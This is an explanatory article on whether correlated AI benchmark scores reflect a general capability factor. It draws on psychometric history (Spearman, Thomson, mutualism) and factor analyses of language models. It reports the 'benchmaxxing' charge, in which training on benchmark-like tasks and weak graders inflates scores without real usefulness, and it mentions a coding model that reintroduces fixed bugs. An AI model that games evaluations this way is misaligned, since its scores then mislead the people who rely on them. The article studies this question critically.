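# Correlated benchmark scores as evidence for a general capability factor in AI models

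## The dispute and the statistics it rests on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One benchmark might contain competition mathematics problems, and another might contain bugs in real software for the model to fix. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the pattern is strong enough that a single number per model captures most of the differences in a large table of scores. Researchers call the dimension behind that number a general capability factor, but the term refers only to the pattern in the scores, not to its cause.

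The cause of the correlation matters because benchmarks influence the direction of the field as well as measuring what models can do. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how a neural network set off a rush into deep learning when it beat its rivals on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012. Developers also have a reason to train for benchmarks, because customers and investors read the scores. Critics suspect that this training produces narrow skills that show up mainly in tests. Others reply that narrow skills could not produce scores that correlate so strongly across different benchmarks.

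### The charge

Its best-known statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said he found it confusing that the models of the time did very well on hard evals (evaluations, a looser word for benchmarks) while their economic impact seemed far behind. His example was a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains.

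Sutskever's more serious explanation concerns how laboratories train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and nobody has to choose which text because laboratories use all of it. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, which somebody has to choose. Sutskever thinks that teams base these tasks partly on the evals, probably without meaning to, because they want the scores to look good at release. If what models learn on one kind of task also carries over weakly to others, the scores will overstate how useful the models are. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever said that the models resemble the first.

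Sutskever offered this as conjecture, based partly on what he had heard about other companies, and he has a commercial interest in the view that the usual method lacks something. The looping bug is an anecdote about 2025 models, and much stronger ones have come out since. He later clarified that scaling up current methods will keep bringing improvements, though something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

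Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, proposed a more specific mechanism for the charge in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that can be scored automatically, and benchmarks come with scoring rules, so almost any benchmark can serve as a template for training tasks. Karpathy describes teams building training tasks that closely resemble those in benchmarks, until the model becomes especially good at each narrow kind of task. This can happen without anyone copying a test question. The practice, known in slang as "benchmaxxing", produces eval-shaped skills, which are learned from benchmark-like tasks and raise benchmark scores but carry over poorly to other work.

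Laboratories have the means to train models on tasks that resemble benchmarks. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with an automatic grader, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding success. Barber and Denain studied the market for these environments for the research group Epoch AI, gathering answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. A typical environment is a software repository with a failing test. The model edits the code, the grader reruns the tests, and training strengthens the strategies that led to a pass. SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted coding benchmark, has nearly the same format. Other environments imitate Airbnb or a Bloomberg terminal, and the grader checks results such as whether the model found the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. An employee of one start-up guessed that requests for training outnumber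 requests for benchmarking by ten or twenty to one. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

Some of what Barber and Denain heard supports the charge fairly directly. One company pays outside developers bounties for new environments, including some built from prominent benchmarks. One researcher thought the best people to make training tasks are probably those who create the benchmarks that get used. A founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other capabilities. Other answers point the opposite way, since an environment that copies a job closely enough teaches a model to do that job, whatever else it does to the scores. Demand is growing for tasks based on office work, such as expense reports and spreadsheets, because laboratories look for what is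 valuable as well as what they can grade. Coding environments are also moving from the SWE-bench format toward the tools that engineers use all day.

It can be hard to tell from outside which of these is happening. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes how the firm Halluminate tests models on financial work, finds where they fail, and builds environments aimed at those failures. Its August 2026 benchmark gave seven leading models 88 due-diligence tasks, which deal professionals wrote from anonymized private-equity transactions. The best average score was 51%. The firm's chief executive says that four of the top five closed-source US laboratories are paying customers. When their models improve on that benchmark, it will be impossible to tell from the score alone whether they have learned due diligence or only how to do the kind of tasks Halluminate designs.

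There is some experimental evidence on narrowness itself. Researchers often divide a benchmark's problems into a training part and a test part. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that reinforcement learning on the training part gave nearly the same test score as training on the test problems themselves. Models with strong scores struggled on stress tests that changed the kind of problem or its difficulty, or posed counterfactual versions. These results make the mechanism credible, but they do not show how much of a leading commercial model's score comes from it.

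In his talk *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (2026), Nick Heiner, who works for the data vendor Surge, suggests that such training could raise benchmark scores and human ratings together at first. The ratings then level off while the scores keep climbing, and eventually the ratings fall. He offers this as an illustration, without measurements, and Surge sells the expert human judgment he recommends as the remedy. His examples of bad graders are more concrete. One, for a story-writing prompt in an instruction-following benchmark, counts how often the letter I appears but doesn't check whether the answer is a story.

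### The reply, and what it has to show

Epoch AI reports in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that a model that scores well in mathematics usually scores well in coding and reasoning too. It reads this as a sign of "a common factor driving AI capabilities". If training gave models only skills specific to individual benchmarks, scores on dissimilar benchmarks should instead be only weakly correlated. Extensive training in competitive programming, for example, would raise the programming score and leave the others unchanged.

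The inference from correlated scores to a general capability assumes that developers did not also train the models for the other benchmarks, though its defenders seldom say so. If one laboratory buys training environments for programming, finance and mathematics, and another does the same with a tenth of the budget, the first laboratory's model will do better in all three fields. Scores across the fields will then correlate even if training in one never improved performance in another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* distinguishes a deep explanation, in which one underlying ability drives performance on every benchmark, from a contingent one, in which developers separately train many unrelated abilities at the same time. Both explanations predict roughly the same pattern of scores.

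So the reply has to establish more than a correlation. Scores must still correlate among models of similar size and date, since a model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, and that alone makes benchmark scores correlate. Training on one kind of task must also improve performance on kinds of task the model was not prepared for, or the skill is narrow. Finally, the common factor must predict performance on work outside benchmarks, because the criticism was about usefulness. Even perfectly correlated benchmarks could all fail to measure something that matters in that work.

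Even a reply that did all this would not show the size of the gap Sutskever complained about, between the scores of all the models and what people get out of using them. Correlations depend only on how models differ from one another, so if benchmark-like training added ten points to every model's score on every benchmark, every correlation would stay the same. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, calls apparent progress an unknown mixture of real gains in general capability, hidden contamination (test material that leaks into training data) and benchmaxxing, and correlations do not reveal the proportions.

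The high correlations do count against one version of the charge, that each laboratory inflated its scores on its own few favourite benchmarks. If that had happened, different models would have high scores on different benchmarks, and the correlations would be low. Any inflation must be fairly even across benchmarks, or small compared with the real differences between models.

### Correlation and the positive manifold

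A correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across the same models. At 1, the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one score from the other. Below 0, models that do better on one benchmark tend to do worse on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one benchmark's scores that the other accounts for, which is only 9% for a correlation of 0.3 and about 53% for 0.73.

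Rank correlation measures how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of the models, rather than on their scores. Suppose five models are listed in order of their mathematics results. If the third model comes first in coding, the first two each drop a place, and the last two stay put, the differences in rank are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. For *n* models whose squared differences add up to *S*, the correlation is 1 − 6*S*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median of 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks. It uses ranks because benchmarks saturate. Scores bunch together near the top of the scale, so the relation between two benchmarks bends away from a straight line.

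Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the pattern in which every pair of tests in a set is positively correlated. They first found it in people, whose scores on different cognitive tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac (2024) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the same pattern in AI models. He treated model releases as the test-takers, and all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive.

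### Components, factors and loadings

Eight benchmarks give 28 pairwise correlations, and 20 give 190. Principal component analysis condenses this table. It gives each model a weighted sum of its benchmark scores, with the weights chosen to spread the models' totals as widely as possible. (A rule fixes the overall size of the weights, since doubling them would otherwise widen the spread.) This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and each later component does the same while staying uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

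Factor analysis instead assumes that an unobserved quantity, the factor, contributes to every score, and that each score also contains a part specific to its benchmark and some random error. The analysis then estimates each benchmark's loading, which is how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor.

In *Factor Analysis*, Tavakol and Wetzel (2020) give an example of four test items with loadings of 0.86, 0.75, 0.66 and 0.58 on a factor. Squaring each loading gives the share of that item's variation that the factor explains, from 74% for the first item to about a third for the last. Adding the squares gives about 2.1, and dividing that by the number of items gives the factor's share of the total variation, 52%.

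Principal component analysis and factor analysis treat noise differently. Principal component analysis summarizes all the variation, including what is peculiar to one benchmark or due to chance, so Tavakol and Wetzel warn that it often inflates loadings. Factor analysis tries to explain only what the benchmarks share. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* calls principal component analysis a descriptive technique and factor analysis a measurement model, and adds that in practice they often give similar results. The difference matters more for interpretation. A principal component is only a summary, whereas factor analysis assumes a hidden cause, so a factor can look like the discovery of a cause that the model assumed from the start. Many separate skills can produce scores that fit the model equally well.

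Both methods always return a largest component or factor, even from random numbers, because some columns of any finite table correlate by chance. Parallel analysis guards against this by comparing the real data with many random tables that have the same number of models and benchmarks. The analyst keeps a component only if it is larger than its counterpart in the random tables. With 156 models and 10 unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for 10% of the variation if there were no chance correlations, but the largest typically accounts for roughly 15%.

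*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis with those dimensions, covering 156 language models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. The paper presents this result as both strong evidence for a general capability and a weakness of current testing, since so many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

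It remains unclear what that thing is, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Tavakol and Wetzel recommend factor analysis as one source of evidence on construct validity, because the loadings show which tests group together. But a high loading on a common factor cannot by itself show that the factor should be called "capability". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark flaws and lists problems with construct validity among the systemic ones, along with the gaming of results.

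### How large a first component to expect

In a simple case the size of the first component follows directly from the correlations. Suppose that *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same value *r*. Put them on a common scale, so that each has a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1 and the total is *k*. No benchmark deserves more weight than another, so the first component weights them equally, and each weight is 1/√*k*. The variance of that weighted sum is 1/*k* times the sum of all the entries in the correlation table. The table has *k* ones on its diagonal and *k*(*k* − 1) entries of *r* elsewhere, which gives a variance of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing by the total gives the share:

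share of the first component = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

If every pair of 12 benchmarks correlates at *r* = 0.73, the first principal component explains 9.03/12 of the variance, or about 75%. At *r* = 0.3 it explains 4.3/12, or about 36%. A factor analysis of the same correlation table gives each benchmark a loading of √*r*, so the factor's share of the variance is just *r*.

| Correlation between every pair of 12 benchmarks | First component | Each of the other 11 components | Single common factor |
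|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% | none |
| 0.3 | 36% | 5.8% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 4.2% | 50% |
| 0.73 | 75% | 2.3% | 73% |

Real correlations vary from pair to pair. Putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share of the variation, because the analysis adjusts the weights to make that share as large as possible. The human figures fit the simple case quite well. Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor in cognitive tests accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation, close to the average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50.

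The share of variation that one component accounts for therefore summarizes the correlations. Someone who reports both that benchmarks correlate at about 0.73 and that one component accounts for 75% of the variation has given the same evidence twice, and neither figure shows why the benchmarks correlate.

Weak correlations are also enough to produce a general factor. In the row for *r* = 0.3, every correlation is positive and the first component is six times as large as any other. With 156 models, parallel analysis would easily retain that component. Yet each benchmark accounts for only 9% of the variation in any other, so a model's mathematics score would be a poor guide to its coding score.

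## How separate skills can produce a general factor

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether positive correlations among tests reveal a single underlying ability. Charles Spearman began the argument in 1904, when he inferred such an ability from schoolchildren's results. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. The reply to Sutskever uses the same inference as Spearman, with AI models in place of children.

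### Spearman's inference

In *General Intelligence*, Spearman (1904) tested 24 village schoolchildren on how finely they could distinguish pitches, shades of light and weights, and collected three gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and a grading were positive, with an average of 0.38. Spearman reasoned that crude measurement makes correlations look weaker than they really are. To correct for this, he used the average correlation among the sensory tests, 0.25, and among the gradings, 0.55. He divided 0.38 by √(0.25 × 0.55) and got about 1. He concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was also what the gradings had in common.

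At a preparatory school, Spearman compared classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and musical talent. The correlations ranged from 0.83, for classics with French, down to 0.40, for pitch with music. When he arranged the subjects in order in a table, the correlations fell almost without exception along each row and down each column, a pattern he called a hierarchy. A single factor explains this pattern well, because the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72, and their correlations with any third test are in the ratio 9 to 8.

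Spearman attributed the correlations to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left the nature of this function for later work but thought the figures showed that it existed.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman had considered that tests might share smaller factors, each common to only a few of them. He expected such factors to produce clusters instead of a hierarchy, with high correlations inside each cluster and low ones between clusters. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, pointed out that this reasoning assumes the clusters don't overlap.

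Thomson used dice to represent factors that tests might share. A boy's score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it, and some dice counted toward several tests. The expected correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of dice in each. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, which gives 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Of the 145 dice in Thomson's ten tests, 109 counted toward only one test each, and the other 36 counted toward two to five tests each.

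The resulting correlations formed an excellent hierarchy. They differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a comparison set in which 19 dice counted toward every test, and Thomson calculated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two sets apart. He and his students then threw the dice 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. They applied Spearman's criterion, on which a value of 1 indicated a general factor, and got an average of 1.04.

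Thomson called the existence of general ability an open question that Spearman's calculations could not settle. Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. Thomson agreed that they were not random, but replied that Spearman's test could not prove a general factor if even one arrangement without such a factor could pass it.

In later work Thomson let chance choose the overlaps. Suppose the mind contains *N* independent elements of equal importance, and each test draws at random on some fraction of them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sets out the derivation. Tests that use fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ will share about *p*₁*p*₂*N* elements, so their expected correlation is

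*p*₁*p*₂*N* / √(*p*₁*N* × *p*₂*N*) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

If both tests use the same fraction *p* of the elements, the expected correlation is *p*. With 1,000 elements and *p* = 0.7, each test uses 700 elements and shares about 490 of them with any other test, and 490/700 is 0.7. With so many elements, chance changes the correlation little, and about 95% of pairs will correlate between 0.68 and 0.72. The formula equals √*p*₁ × √*p*₂, the correlation that one general factor would produce if each test had a loading of √*p* on it. Yet twelve tests with *p* = 0.7 would have only about 14 of the 1,000 elements in common.

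Setting *p* at 0.73 in Thomson's model reproduces the median correlation that Epoch AI found between AI benchmarks. Because Thomson's model has no single general ability, this weakens the inference from correlated scores to such an ability. But it doesn't support the claim that training produces narrow skills. If 73% of the elements behind one benchmark also serve any other, improving those elements for one benchmark helps on the rest.

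### Mutualism and process overlap

Abilities can also become correlated by helping one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier and better reasoning helps a child learn words. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, describe this as mutualism and borrow its equations from the ecology of species that benefit each other. Each ability has its own limit, set by genes and environment, and the limits are uncorrelated across abilities. Growth stops when each ability reaches its own limit plus a contribution from every other ability:

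*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the final level of an ability, *K*ᵢ is its limit, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability *j*. Even weak links can produce substantial correlations. With twelve abilities whose limits vary equally, if each gains only 0.07 points for every point in each of the others, the final levels of any two correlate at about 0.63. When all the links are equal, the model implies the same table of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so no analysis of that table could distinguish the two models.

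Process overlap theory is a more specific version of Thomson's idea. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, object that Thomson never said what his elements were. They propose that test questions draw on several general attention processes and on others specific to verbal or spatial material. Many questions need some of the attention processes, but no single process is needed for all of them. Strength in one process can make up for weakness in another only within a domain, so someone with excellent spatial skills will still fail a spatial puzzle if their attention fails. On this theory, the general factor is a consequence of the correlations and doesn't correspond to anything in the mind.

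van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If several poor thermometers agree, they do so because temperature causes all the readings. An economic index also summarizes many figures, but it doesn't cause any of them. Factor analysis produces a number in both cases.

### What defenders of a general ability reply

Tredoux sides with Spearman, arguing that any element in Thomson's random version can contribute to any test, so each one is already a small piece of general ability and Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into parts. Tredoux also argues that chance doesn't explain the correlations, because their size depends on the fraction of elements that each test needs, which is an assumption of the model.

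The psychologist Cyril Burt had made a similar point in 1940, when he wrote that a bushel of wheat remains a bushel even if someone insists that it consists of innumerable grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, quote him with approval, though they think no one can yet choose between Spearman's and Thomson's theories on statistical or biological grounds. They suggest that many unrelated features of the brain may add up to a general ability, which then affects performance on every test. The brain measures available to them accounted for at most about 20% of the variation in the general factor.

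Other defenders, such as Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, objected that Thomson's model makes wrong predictions. Under the model, very narrow tests should draw on few elements and so have low loadings on the general factor, but some have high loadings. Jensen and Eysenck also noted that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability and leaves the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that these findings are robust, and suggest that a general process, overlap and mutualism may all contribute.

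The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that when a large sample of people take two different and varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets correlate highly, though it calls the cause of the correlations a mystery. This agreement shows that the factor isn't an accident of the choice of tests. But Thomson's model also predicts it, since two broad sets of tests would draw on much the same elements. Genetic data are similarly ambiguous. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* reports that a common factor accounts for 46.8% of the genetic variance in 12 cognitive tests, but many genes with overlapping effects could produce such a factor.

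Burt's point about the wheat holds when the aim is to rank people or predict their scores, because a single ability and a large pool of shared elements will give the same ranking. For AI models, the dispute is also about what happens when a developer trains for one kind of task, and that depends on what causes the correlation.

### Three ways to get a high correlation between benchmarks

The contingent explanation, in which developers pay for many unrelated skills at once, is easy to put into numbers. Let a model's scores in mathematics and coding both rise with the developer's total budget, and let each also have a part of its own, which depends on how well that particular team did. The budget part varies across models with a variance of 3, and each skill's own part has a variance of 1, unrelated to anything else. Each score then has a total variance of 4, of which the two scores share 3,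 so they correlate at

*r* = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

If twelve benchmarks were built this way, the first principal component would account for 77% of the variation, and each benchmark would have a loading of 0.87 on a single factor. Those figures resemble the real ones, but the factor here is money. Spearman himself gave a similar example, in which two people's fortunes rise and fall together because both own shares in the same stock, even though neither person's wealth affects the other's.

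This explanation works only if budgets differ much more than priorities do. If the two variances were equal, the correlation would fall to 0.5, and it would fall further if developers improved coding by neglecting mathematics.

Removing the common component from benchmark scores can leave negative correlations even when there are no such trade-offs. Krakauer removed it from five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a surplus on one benchmark has to be offset by deficits on others. With five benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of about −1/4, almost exactly what he found. Only the departures from that average are informative,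 such as the positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

Release dates can produce a high correlation too. Suppose newer models score higher on two benchmarks, release date explains 60% of the variation in each, and the benchmarks share nothing else. Each score then correlates with release date at √0.6, or about 0.77, and the two scores correlate with each other at √0.6 × √0.6, which is 0.6. The 60% figure is realistic, since Krakauer found that a straight-line trend in release date explained 47% to 72% of the variation in individual benchmarks.

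Spearman faced the same difficulty with age. In another of his groups, children with sharper senses seemed to be less intelligent, with a correlation of −0.39 after he corrected for measurement error. Age was strongly related to both measures, but in opposite directions. When he removed its influence, the correlation became +0.41. A third variable can therefore hide a relation as well as create one. In the example with release dates, adjusting for date would lower the correlation from 0.6 to zero. Whether to adjust is harder to decide with real models, because greater capability is one of the ways newer models differ from older ones, and the adjustment removes that difference along with everything else that changed over time.

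Two benchmarks can correlate almost perfectly even when models fail nearly all of one of them. Suppose five models score 40%, 55%, 70%, 80% and 90% on one benchmark, and on a second benchmark of 1,000 questions they answer 5, 10, 16, 19 and 24 correctly. The best model gets more than 97% of the second benchmark wrong, but the two sets of scores correlate at 0.998, because a correlation doesn't depend on the average or scale of either set. A benchmark can therefore have a high loading on the general factor even if every model fails almost all of it. In practice, though, luck on a few questions could easily disturb such small differences in scores.

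Ilić and Gignac prefer to use "general intelligence" for the pattern of correlations and treat the level of ability as a separate matter, because a general factor appears in people at all levels of ability. Many people in AI use the term to mean roughly human-level performance. Under Ilić and Gignac's definition, a group of weak models could show plenty of general intelligence. The definition is reasonable, but models can meet it without being able to do the work someone needs.

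If every model scores zero on a task, or every model gets full marks, the task can't be included in the analysis. Its scores have no variance, so calculating its correlation with other tasks would mean dividing by zero. A general factor can therefore describe only tasks on which current models differ, and a task they all fail cannot make the factor weaker.

### Differences between models and changes within one model

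These correlations compare different models, whereas the charge of narrow training concerns what happens inside one model when a developer trains it on a particular kind of task. Van der Maas and colleagues explain the distinction with chess. Differences in practice may explain why some people play better than others, but a researcher can learn almost nothing from that about how anyone chooses a move.

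Two skills can be positively correlated across models even when training a model on one makes it worse at the other. Suppose models from a small, a medium and a large laboratory score 40, 60 and 80 respectively in both coding and mathematics. Each laboratory then trains its model further on coding, which raises its coding score by 5 points and lowers its mathematics score by 5. The coding scores are now 45, 65 and 85, and the mathematics scores are 35, 55 and 75. The correlation between the two scores across the three models is 1 both before and after this training.

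The explanations discussed so far all produce positive correlations between models, but they differ on what training would do.

| Why benchmark scores correlate | Effect of training one model on one kind of task |
|---|---|
| One ability drives every score | Other scores rise if the training improves that ability, but not if it improves only the part specific to the task |
| Benchmarks draw on overlapping elements | Other scores rise to the extent that they use the elements the training improved |
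| Abilities help one another grow | Other scores rise somewhat, even if each link is weak |
| Larger budgets pay for more of every skill | No effect on other scores |
| Newer models are better at everything | No effect on other scores, if date is the only thing they share |

Even if a general ability explains why benchmark scores correlate, each score also partly reflects skills specific to that benchmark. A developer could train only those skills, which would raise the score without making the model better at other tasks. Finding a general factor therefore doesn't rule out narrow training. To learn how far a skill carries over, researchers have to train a model on one kind of task and compare its results on other kinds before and after.

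### Why similar models correlate less

The size of a correlation also depends on which models a researcher includes. In the budget example, a budget variance of 3 gave a correlation of 0.75. If the researcher keeps only developers with similar budgets, so that the budget variance falls to 1 while each skill's own variance stays at 1, the correlation drops to 0.5. At a budget variance of one third, it is 0.25. Budget has the same effect on each model's scores in all three cases, but when budgets vary less, differences specific to each skill account for a larger share of the variation in scores. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

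Krakauer's figures show a decline of this kind but don't establish why it happened. Across four benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.90 among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the next half-year, and 0.43 among four from the period after that. He connects the decline with models trained to reason at length, which pulled ahead on some kinds of task but not others. Other explanations are possible, because models from a single short period are likely to resemble one another and scores near the top of a benchmark have little room to differ, both of which can lower correlations. Krakauer also acknowledges that four models are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

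Spearman faced the same puzzle with students at Columbia University, whose marks in different subjects correlated less than those of his schoolchildren. He attributed this to specialization, since students choose a group of subjects and put most of their effort into them. But a university also selects its students, which would lower the correlations even if everyone studied every subject equally.

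Because of range restriction, weak correlations among the latest models would not show that a common factor had disappeared. The factor may still clearly separate these models from older or smaller ones. Range restriction also means that a strong correlation across many years of models is of limited use to a customer choosing among three current leaders. That correlation comes largely from differences between good and bad models, and the customer has already ruled out the bad ones.

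## Factor analyses that remove model size and release date

Model size and release date are the easiest rival explanations to check, because an analyst can often look both up. Larger and newer models tend to be better at everything, which is enough to make scores correlate. If size or date fully explained the correlations, they would disappear among models of the same size or the same date. The earliest factor analyses of AI models did not adjust for either, but one of them includes enough figures to try adjusting for size.

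### Three factors, then one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed published scores for 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and ranged in size from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, and the researchers concluded that language models' capabilities are not monolithic.

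The analysis had almost as many tasks as models, which makes its results fragile, and the standard measures of fit were poor. A second method that works better with small samples gave nearly the same three groups of tasks. But the reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Scores on each factor average zero across the 29 models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 on reasoning, and no other model scored above 1.04. Those two account for 78% of the variation in reasoning scores, so the factor mostly reflects how far ahead OpenAI's best models were on one group of tasks.

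The evidence that language modelling is a separate ability is stronger. The factor covers four tasks that measure how well a model predicts text, which is also the goal of pre-training. Instruction tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with this factor and at 0.44 with reasoning. For each of OpenAI's three smaller GPT-3 models, the tuned version scored lower on language modelling than the original. Instruction tuning apparently made the models worse at predicting raw text, even though it made them more useful.

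Ilić and Gignac started with far more models. In March 2024 they collected scores for 3,862 from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the platform Hugging Face ranked models that anyone can download. Many were slight variations on one another, so the researchers cut the sample to 591, though larger samples gave similar results. All the correlations among 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. The researchers had also expected four narrower factors, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge, but they found only one, which combined reading with knowledge.

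Nine of the 12 tests consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many school and professional subjects, so the set was less varied than it might appear. The correlations also did not follow subject matter very closely. European history correlated at 0.94 with health knowledge, while two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. Noise in short tests lowers correlations, but Spearman's correction for it raises that figure only to 0.44. If the tests measured the abilities they are named after, the two mathematics sets should have correlated more strongly.

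### Why "achievement" and not "intelligence"

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than general intelligence, partly because of the choice of tests. Broad intelligence tests for people include spatial puzzles, but the leaderboard had none, so the general factor may look stronger than it would in a more varied set. The leaderboard also measured fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) poorly, because two of the three tests meant to measure it were mathematics tests.

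Their other reason is closer to the dispute over narrow training. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define intelligence by success on novel tasks, so a person or machine that has studied the answers can pass a test without much intelligence. Ilić and Gignac mention Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued at the time that the win did not show intelligence, because IBM had designed Watson for *Jeopardy!* questions and it would probably do badly on reasoning tasks. Gignac and Szodorai conclude that the evidence on current AI favours achievement and expertise over intelligence, while Ilić and Gignac leave the question open.

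The contingent explanation also predicts an achievement factor, since some developers teach their models more of everything. To separate achievement from intelligence, a researcher needs tasks that no developer has prepared a model for.

### How the choice of models and tests changes the count

The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method for evaluating AI models, objects altogether to this use of factor analysis. The team argues that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests, and that neither condition holds for AI. An ability that all models of one generation have, or that none of them has, cannot appear as a factor, but it may appear as one in the next generation. The team points out that Burnell and colleagues found three factors, an early study by Ilić found one, and an analysis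 by Epoch AI found two. In the team's own method, researchers define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a question demands.

In Krakauer's data, the first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. When he added a sixth benchmark, a harder version of MMLU, only nine models had complete scores, and the share dropped to 62%, although the models themselves had not changed. Scores on the new benchmark had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a coding benchmark.

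The disagreement over the number of factors is less serious than it looks, because "three abilities" and "one general ability plus some narrower ones" can describe the same table of correlations. Burnell and colleagues allowed their three factors to correlate. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, and reasoning correlated with language modelling at 0.22. A single factor above all three would reproduce those figures if its loadings were about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling, since 0.51 × 0.43 is 0.22. That isn't evidence for such a factor, because a single factor can fit most sets of three positive correlations. Since the number of factors is partly a choice about how to present the results, it is more useful to ask how much of the correlation remains after removing obvious shared causes such as model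 size and release date.

### Removing model size

All three of those factors correlate with model size: comprehension at 0.70, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.49. (Burnell and colleagues used the logarithm of the parameter count, because the largest model was more than a thousand times the size of the smallest.) A partial correlation estimates how closely two things would correlate among models of equal size. It subtracts the correlation that size alone would produce, then rescales by the variation that size leaves unexplained. For comprehension and language modelling this gives

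(0.43 − 0.70 × 0.49) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.49²)) = 0.14

The same calculation gives 0.25 for comprehension and reasoning and −0.04 for reasoning and language modelling. Size could therefore account for most of the correlation between the three broad abilities in these early models. But with only 29 models, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.4.

In the larger sample, by contrast, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and parameter count, so size accounted for less than a third of the variation in the factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. Half of the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and models of similar size could differ a lot in quality.

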